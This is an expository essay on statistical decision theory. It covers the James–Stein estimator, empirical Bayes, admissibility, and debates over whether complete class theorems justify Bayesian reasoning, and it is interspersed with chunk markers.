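The flat prior is also less neutral than it looks. Doubling the radius of a ball in p dimensions multiplies its volume by 2ᵖ, so with ten means the flat prior gives a ball of twice the radius 1,024 times as much weight. People who adopt it because they know nothing about each mean are in effect assuming that ξ lies extremely far from any point they could name, and at such distances shrinking achieves almost nothing.

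### Two explanations of the gain

A frequentist can accept the theorem without a prior, because the James–Stein estimator has lower risk than the usual estimator whatever the true means are. The minimax criterion alone would not reveal this improvement, since the supremum of the risk is p for both estimators.

The guarantee holds for any origin, but the gain is larger when the origin is nearer the true means. Stein observed that the usual estimator is the best of those for which adding a constant to the data adds the same constant to the estimate. Any admissible estimator of three or more means therefore involves an arbitrary choice. Frequentists who want a large gain must use some opinion about the means to choose an origin, although the guarantee still holds if that opinion is wrong.

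Bayesians see the inadmissibility of X as a fault of the flat prior, and they can derive shrinkage from a better one. If the means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A, the posterior mean is (1 − 1/(A + 1))X, which shrinks every measurement by the same fraction. If A is unknown, they can estimate it from the data. Under this prior, each Xᵢ has variance A + 1, and (p − 2)/‖X‖² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(A + 1). Substituting this estimate gives the James–Stein estimator. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because it estimates the prior from the observations.

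For ten means, the following table compares the risks of the usual estimator, the James–Stein estimator and the Bayes rule that assumes A = 1 and so halves every measurement.

| ‖ξ‖² | Usual estimator | James–Stein | Bayes rule for A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 30 | 10 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.4 | 27.5 |

If the prior is right, ‖ξ‖² averages 10 and the Bayes rule has an average risk of 5, compared with 6 for James–Stein. If the means are much larger than the prior suggests, the Bayes rule becomes far worse than the usual estimator, while James–Stein is never worse than the usual estimator. The Bayes rule is still admissible, because its average risk under its prior is finite and every other rule's is higher.

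Brown's baseball data provide a practical example of this danger. One of his methods was a generalised Bayes rule whose weighting treated a player's ability as unrelated to his number of at-bats, but better hitters bat more often. The rule scored 0.884, slightly worse than predicting the overall mean for everyone.

Empirical Bayes does not fully satisfy strict Bayesians, who fix the prior before seeing the data. The James–Stein estimator is also itself inadmissible. When ‖X‖² is below p − 2, its multiplier is negative and reverses the sign of every measurement. Replacing negative multipliers with 0 gives an estimator that dominates it, but that estimator is inadmissible too.

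William Strawderman answered both objections in 1971 for problems with five or more means. He treated A as unknown and gave it a prior, so that the weights over all the states added up to 1. With six or more means, for instance, a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 for the shrinkage fraction 1/(A + 1) is enough. The resulting Bayes rules are admissible and dominate the usual estimator, so a Bayesian can adopt one as an expression of belief and a frequentist can adopt it for its risk function.

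### Pooling unrelated quantities

The theorem does not require the means to be related. In their 1977 article, Efron and Morris added the proportion of foreign cars in Chicago to the batting averages. Vassend and colleagues use this example to show that the estimates also depend on how the data are recorded. If 40 per cent of the cars in a sample are foreign, shrinking towards the overall mean of about 27 per cent lowers the estimate. But the statistician could have recorded instead that 60 per cent are domestic, and shrinking would lower that estimate too. The two estimates then total less than 100 per cent. Shrinking lowers the expected total error whichever way the data are recorded, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one way to the other.

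Vassend and colleagues conclude that estimation depends partly on goals. People who want to minimise total error should shrink their estimates, while people who care about each quantity individually may keep the usual ones. They argue that this conflicts with the view that probabilities are rational degrees of belief. If a Bayesian regards two quantities as independent, the expected total loss splits into a separate part for each, so evidence about cars should not affect an estimate of Clemente's ability. In their view, such Bayesians must either reject Stein's result or treat their priors as mere tools.

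The conflict is narrower than this suggests, because Stein's theorem shows only that the usual estimator is dominated, not that every estimator treating the quantities separately is. A Bayesian could give each mean its own independent normal prior. The Bayes rule would then shrink each measurement towards the centre of its own prior and ignore the other measurements. This rule is admissible even when the loss is total error, for the same reason as the Bayes rule for A = 1. Bayesians who consider cars irrelevant to baseball can therefore estimate the two separately without using a dominated rule, as long as they do not adopt a flat prior for every quantity.

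The statisticians Perlman and Chaudhuri, whom Vassend and colleagues cite, argued in 2012 that one should not shrink at all unless prior information singles out a point to shrink towards. Without such information, shrinking usually makes little difference to the risk. With ten means and a squared distance of 1,000 between ξ and the chosen point, the James–Stein estimator lowers the risk from 10 to about 9.94. The gain is large only when the means lie close to the chosen point relative to the measurement error, as the abilities of professional hitters do. Even then, it matters only to someone who cares about the total error. A baseball manager with no interest in Chicago's cars has no reason to accept a worse estimate of Clemente's ability in exchange for a better estimate about the cars.

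## Where supporters and critics of the argument disagree

The usual estimator of a single normal mean is admissible, but no ordinary prior makes it a Bayes rule. The finite theorem therefore does not extend to one of the most common problems in statistics. Demski, who defends the argument in *Complete Class*, treats only finite problems and concedes that the case for Bayesian decisions is weaker in unbounded ones. Some critics object to the argument even in finite problems, where nobody disputes the theorem.

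### Infinitely many states

A small problem, simplified from one by Duanmu and Roy, shows that an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule. A coin lands heads with an unknown probability g, which is above 0 and at most 1. A statistician sees one toss and estimates g, and the loss is the squared error. Always answering 0 is admissible, because every other rule has a higher risk when g is small enough. But it is not a Bayes rule, because every prior puts all its weight on positive values of g, which makes the best estimate after heads positive. The rule would be Bayes if the set of states included the limit g = 0.

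Wald excluded such gaps by assuming that the set of states is compact. His 1947 theorem, as Duanmu and Roy state it, also requires a compact set of actions, a loss and a probability density that vary continuously with the state, and a unique Bayes rule for each prior. Under these conditions, every Bayes rule is admissible, and the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class. The set of states is not compact when the state is a normal mean that could lie anywhere on the real line.

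Without compactness, weaker results still hold. If the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without limit for extreme actions, as squared error does, then under some further conditions every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. In the coin problem, a statistician who is certain that g is 1/n always answers 1/n, and as n grows these rules approach the rule of always answering 0. But a limit of Bayes rules can be inadmissible. The usual estimator is a limit of Bayes rules for normal priors with ever larger variances, however many means there are, yet it is inadmissible when there are three or more.

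A second result covers *exponential families*, a class of distributions that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson. With a similar loss, every admissible estimator in such a family is a generalised Bayes rule. Again the converse fails, sometimes badly. For example, a statistician can estimate the variance of a normal distribution from n observations by summing the squared deviations from their average and dividing by either n or n − 1. Each estimator is generalised Bayes for a different standard weighting of the states. Let r be the estimated variance divided by the true one, and let the loss be r − log r − 1. Dividing by n then has the higher risk in every state, by log(n/(n − 1)) − 1/n, which is about 0.19 for two observations.

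Both results show that an admissible rule corresponds to something like a prior, but neither shows that a rule derived from a weighting of the states is admissible.

### Repairs with unusual priors

Ordinary probability is *countably additive*, which means that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. A *finitely additive* prior must obey this rule only for finitely many events. In the coin problem, such a prior can give probability 1 to every interval from 0 to ε, however small ε is. Always answering 0 then has an average risk of 0, so it is a Bayes rule after all.

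David Heath and William Sudderth proved a general theorem of this kind in 1978, but for a weaker condition than admissibility. A rule δ is *extended admissible* if no rule δ′ improves on it by at least some fixed amount in every state, that is, if there is no δ′ and no ε > 0 with

R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) − ε for every θ.

The James–Stein estimator dominates the usual estimator of three or more means, but its improvement shrinks towards zero as the means move away from the origin, so the usual estimator is still extended admissible. Heath and Sudderth showed that when the loss is bounded, which excludes squared error on the whole real line, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for finitely additive priors.

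In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) require only that the loss have a lower bound, and they allow randomised rules to use finitely additive probabilities. Every decision problem then has a minimal complete class, and every admissible rule is a Bayes rule.

One of their examples shows how strange this randomising is. A forecaster gives probability p to an event and 1 − p to its complement. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors, plus a penalty of 1 if p is on the wrong side of 1/2. If the event does not happen, every forecast above 1/2 loses more than 1.5, but a randomised forecast that gives probability 1 to every interval just above 1/2, however short, has an average loss of exactly 1.5. Nobody could carry out such a forecast, since any number the forecaster announced would lose more than 1.5 in that case.

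Schervish and colleagues concede that some priors have no Bayes rule, because the average risk can approach its lower bound without reaching it. They also have to average over observations first and states second, since the order can change the answer. They do not compute posterior probabilities, which is a serious loss because in finite problems the argument leads to updating by Bayes' theorem as well as to minimising average risk. Under the finitely additive prior for the coin, heads has probability 0. Answering 0 after tails and 1 after heads therefore also has an average risk of 0, so the prior does not determine what to do after heads.

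Duanmu and Roy (2021) instead use *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. The statistician with the coin can then be certain that g is a positive infinitesimal. They prove, with no conditions on the model or the loss, that a rule with finite risk is extended admissible if and only if its average risk under some prior that allows infinitesimals is within an infinitesimal of the minimum. Their proof applies the separation argument from the finite theorem to an infinite set of states that shares the relevant properties of finite sets.

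Under a normal prior with infinite variance K² on each of d normal means, the usual estimator has an average risk of d, and the minimum possible average risk is dK²/(K² + 1). The gap, d/(K² + 1), is infinitesimal for every d, including d ≥ 3, where the James–Stein estimator dominates the usual one.

The proof of admissibility compares the gap with the prior weight of a small region around each ordinary state, which is of the order of 1/Kᵈ for d means. With one mean, the gap is negligible relative to the weight. A rule that dominated the usual estimator would lower the average risk by more than the gap allows, so the usual estimator is admissible. With two means, the gap and the weight are of the same order and the method is inconclusive, although Stein proved admissibility using a different method. With three or more, the gap is far larger than the weight, so the comparison does not rule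 out a dominating rule.

Duanmu and Roy asked whether admissibility itself has a similar description, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) gives one. If a rule is admissible, some prior gives every ordinary state a positive weight, possibly infinitesimal, and makes the rule exactly optimal among ordinary rules. This restores the form of the finite theorem, including full support.

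Whether the theorem holds depends on what counts as a prior. Someone who accepts only countably additive priors with ordinary numbers has to give up the theorem for a normal mean. Allowing infinitesimal probabilities preserves it, but the proofs show only that a suitable prior exists, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold one as an opinion. A practical statistician might avoid the choice by arguing that every real problem is finite, because instruments have limited range and precision. The usual estimator is then inadmissible even for one mean, because cutting off estimates outside the possible range improves it.

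### Beliefs and implied priors

Even in a finite problem, the theorem does not require people to maximise expected utility under their own beliefs. Suppose a farmer values only apples. In a normal world, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. In a strange world, planting apples yields none and planting carrots yields five. The farmer is 99 per cent sure that the world is normal, but plants carrots. The expected harvest is 0.05 apples, compared with 9.9 from planting apples. Planting carrots still dominates planting nothing, and no alternative dominates planting carrots, because no other option yields as many apples in the strange world.

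Planting carrots maximises the expected harvest under any prior that gives the strange world a probability of at least 2/3. The theorem guarantees that such a prior exists, but the farmer does not hold one. The argument's premises do not involve the probabilities of states, so they cannot exclude a choice that conflicts with the farmer's own probabilities.

A reader of Demski's essay made a related criticism using Nash bargaining, in which two parties pick the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. The outcome is Pareto optimal, so it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, but the parties did not use those weights to find it. The reader called the weighted sum a rationalisation of the outcome and said the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed, and wanted to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the comparison would lead to.

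The minimax rule for the machine has the same feature. If the cost of running a faulty machine rises from 10 to 20, the fault probability for which the minimax rule is Bayes falls from 47 to 31 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about the machine. A real opinion about how likely the machine is to be faulty would not depend on that cost.

A supporter can answer, as Savage did, that an implied prior is still worth knowing. The farmer who plants carrots is acting as if the strange world were at least twice as probable as the normal one, and might choose differently after noticing this. But calling the farmer irrational requires a further premise that links choices to beliefs. An obvious one is that a 99 per cent belief should be treated like a 99 per cent chance in a lottery with known odds. Since the argument already values coin tosses at their average, this premise implies that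 the farmer should plant apples, with no need for the complete class theorem. The dispute is then about whether beliefs should be treated like known chances, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

### What admissibility excludes without likelihoods

Admissibility rules out the policy of stopping the machine only when the alarm is silent, but this depends on the operator knowing how often the alarm goes off in each state. Demski finds it strange to assume such likelihoods in an argument meant to justify the use of probability, and removes them by making the observation part of the state. For instance, a world where the temperature is zero and the thermometer reads one is then a different state from a world where the thermometer reads zero. Every likelihood becomes 0 or 1, and the theorem still holds.

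For the machine, this gives four states. The table shows the loss of each rule.

| Rule | Sound, alarm | Sound, silence | Faulty, alarm | Faulty, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop only on an alarm | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop only on silence | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

No row dominates another, and no randomised rule dominates any row. If the operator stops with probability a after an alarm and b after silence, the four losses are 2a, 2b, 10(1 − a) and 10(1 − b). Lowering a reduces the first loss but increases the third, and raising a does the reverse. Changing b affects the second and fourth losses in the same way, so every rule is admissible.

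Stopping the machine only when the alarm is silent is now optimal under a prior with full support. One such prior gives a probability of 45 per cent to a working machine with an alarm, 45 per cent to a faulty machine with silence, and 5 per cent to each of the other two states. An operator with this prior believes that the alarm usually goes off when nothing is wrong.

With the original likelihoods, only rules with b = 0 or a = 1 are admissible, and these form two of the four sides of the square that plots a against b. Without the likelihoods, every rule in the square is admissible, so the other rules were inadmissible only because of the likelihoods.

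Adding enough possible worlds can have a similar effect even when the likelihoods are kept. Suppose the operator could also respond to an alarm by flooding the machine. Add a world in which the alarm is certain to go off and the owner pays a fortune to anyone who responds this way. No rule that responds to the alarm differently can then dominate a rule that floods the machine. One can invent such a world for any act, however foolish.

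How much this matters depends on whom the argument is meant to persuade. Admissibility still excludes most rules for a frequentist who has measured the alarm's error rates and so accepts the likelihoods but not the prior, but it excludes none of the operator's rules for someone who doubts all probabilities. A supporter could insist that the prior over the four states match the measured error rates, which would again eliminate the rule of stopping only when the alarm is silent. But that requirement constrains beliefs and does not follow from dominance.

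### Admissible rules that perform badly

Suppose a statistician has to estimate ten normal means and guesses 0 for all of them without looking at the data. This rule is admissible because it has zero risk when every mean is 0, and any rule that matches it there must also always guess 0. The James–Stein estimator is inadmissible, but when the squared distance of the means from the origin is 100, its risk is about 9.4, compared with 100 for the constant guess. The constant guess has the lower risk only when that squared distance is less than about 4.7.

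Jacob Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, objects to treating admissibility as decisive. He compares Bayes rules to local optima, and would rather have a rule that is close to the global optimum but not locally optimal than a local optimum far from the global one. The advice to use a Bayes rule also leaves the statistician with an enormous choice of priors, whereas the minimax criterion specifies what to do. A minimax rule is often Bayes for some prior, but the reason for choosing it is that it minimises the worst-case risk.

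Steinhardt also points to *online learning*. For example, someone who bets on horse races after seeing other people's bets can use methods that guarantee doing nearly as well as the best of those bettors in the long run, without a probability model of the races.

The Bayesian side replied in that exchange that if every local optimum is Bayesian, then non-Bayesian rules have something intrinsically wrong with them, and that when a frequentist method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation. The Bayesian side also conceded that Steinhardt's criticism would have force if nobody could find the superior rules. For example, "buy the winning lottery ticket" beats every sensible plan, but no method of reasoning could produce it. Duanmu and Roy express a similar reservation when they say that one should discard dominated rules, "computational issues notwithstanding".

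It is easy to find an estimator that improves on James–Stein, but that is not a reason to prefer the constant guess. To choose between the two, a statistician needs to know how large the differences in risk are and which states matter, and admissibility provides neither.

Admissibility can still reveal faults that other standards miss. In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) consider forecasting the next toss of a coin by the proportion of heads so far. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The forecasts are self-consistent because, if the coin followed them, the next forecast would on average equal the current one. But if every toss so far has been tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite if heads comes up next. The risk is therefore infinite for every coin that can land either way. Adding half a head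 and half a tail to the count gives a rule that has finite risk and dominates the original.

They compare admissibility with three other standards. The first requires a test to keep its error guarantee no matter when the experimenter stops collecting data, the second requires a prediction set to contain the next value with a stated probability, and the third requires a strategy's long-run average risk to reach the lowest possible value in each state. For every pair of the four standards, they construct a forecasting system that meets one and fails the other.

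Part of this is unsurprising, since the standards apply to different components of a system and Polson and Zantedeschi do not claim that the standards conflict in practice. They suggest taking the procedures that meet whichever standard is required and choosing the one with the lowest average risk under a prior. A Bayesian can accept that, but the complete class theorem does not provide the reason for imposing the standard.

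### Choosing from the options at hand

The economist Charles Manski accepts that people should avoid dominated actions, but not that they must maximise expected utility. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), later published as *Actualist Rationality* (2011), describes a farmer who must plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow without knowing costs, yields or prices. The usual arguments for expected utility require the farmer's choices to be consistent across many hypothetical menus. Manski replies that the farmer only wants to choose well from the actual menu. If the farmer has no probabilities for the states, he argues, the only prescription everyone should accept is to avoid dominated actions. Maximising expected utility and minimising maximum regret are then two of several reasonable methods.

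In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because removing an option the rule would not select can change which of the remaining options it selects. Manski replies that Chernoff never argued that the resulting decisions have worse consequences.

Demski shares Manski's dislike of hypothetical choices but thinks Manski was wrong to dismiss the complete class theorem, which relies on dominance in the problem the person actually faces. They still exclude the same rules in finite problems with randomisation, as the finite version of the theorem shows. Demski takes this as support for Bayesian reasoning. Manski thinks a farmer who reaches an undominated choice by some other method has done nothing wrong, and the theorem is no reason to disagree.

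The theorem also meets Manski's demand only if the problem is really to choose a plan before the evidence arrives. Once the alarm has gone off, the operator can only run the machine or stop it. Running is better if the machine is sound and stopping is better if it is faulty, so neither action dominates the other, even when the alarm's error rates are known. The argument against the rule of stopping only when the alarm is silent depends on averaging over both possible signals, and by then the operator knows which one occurred.
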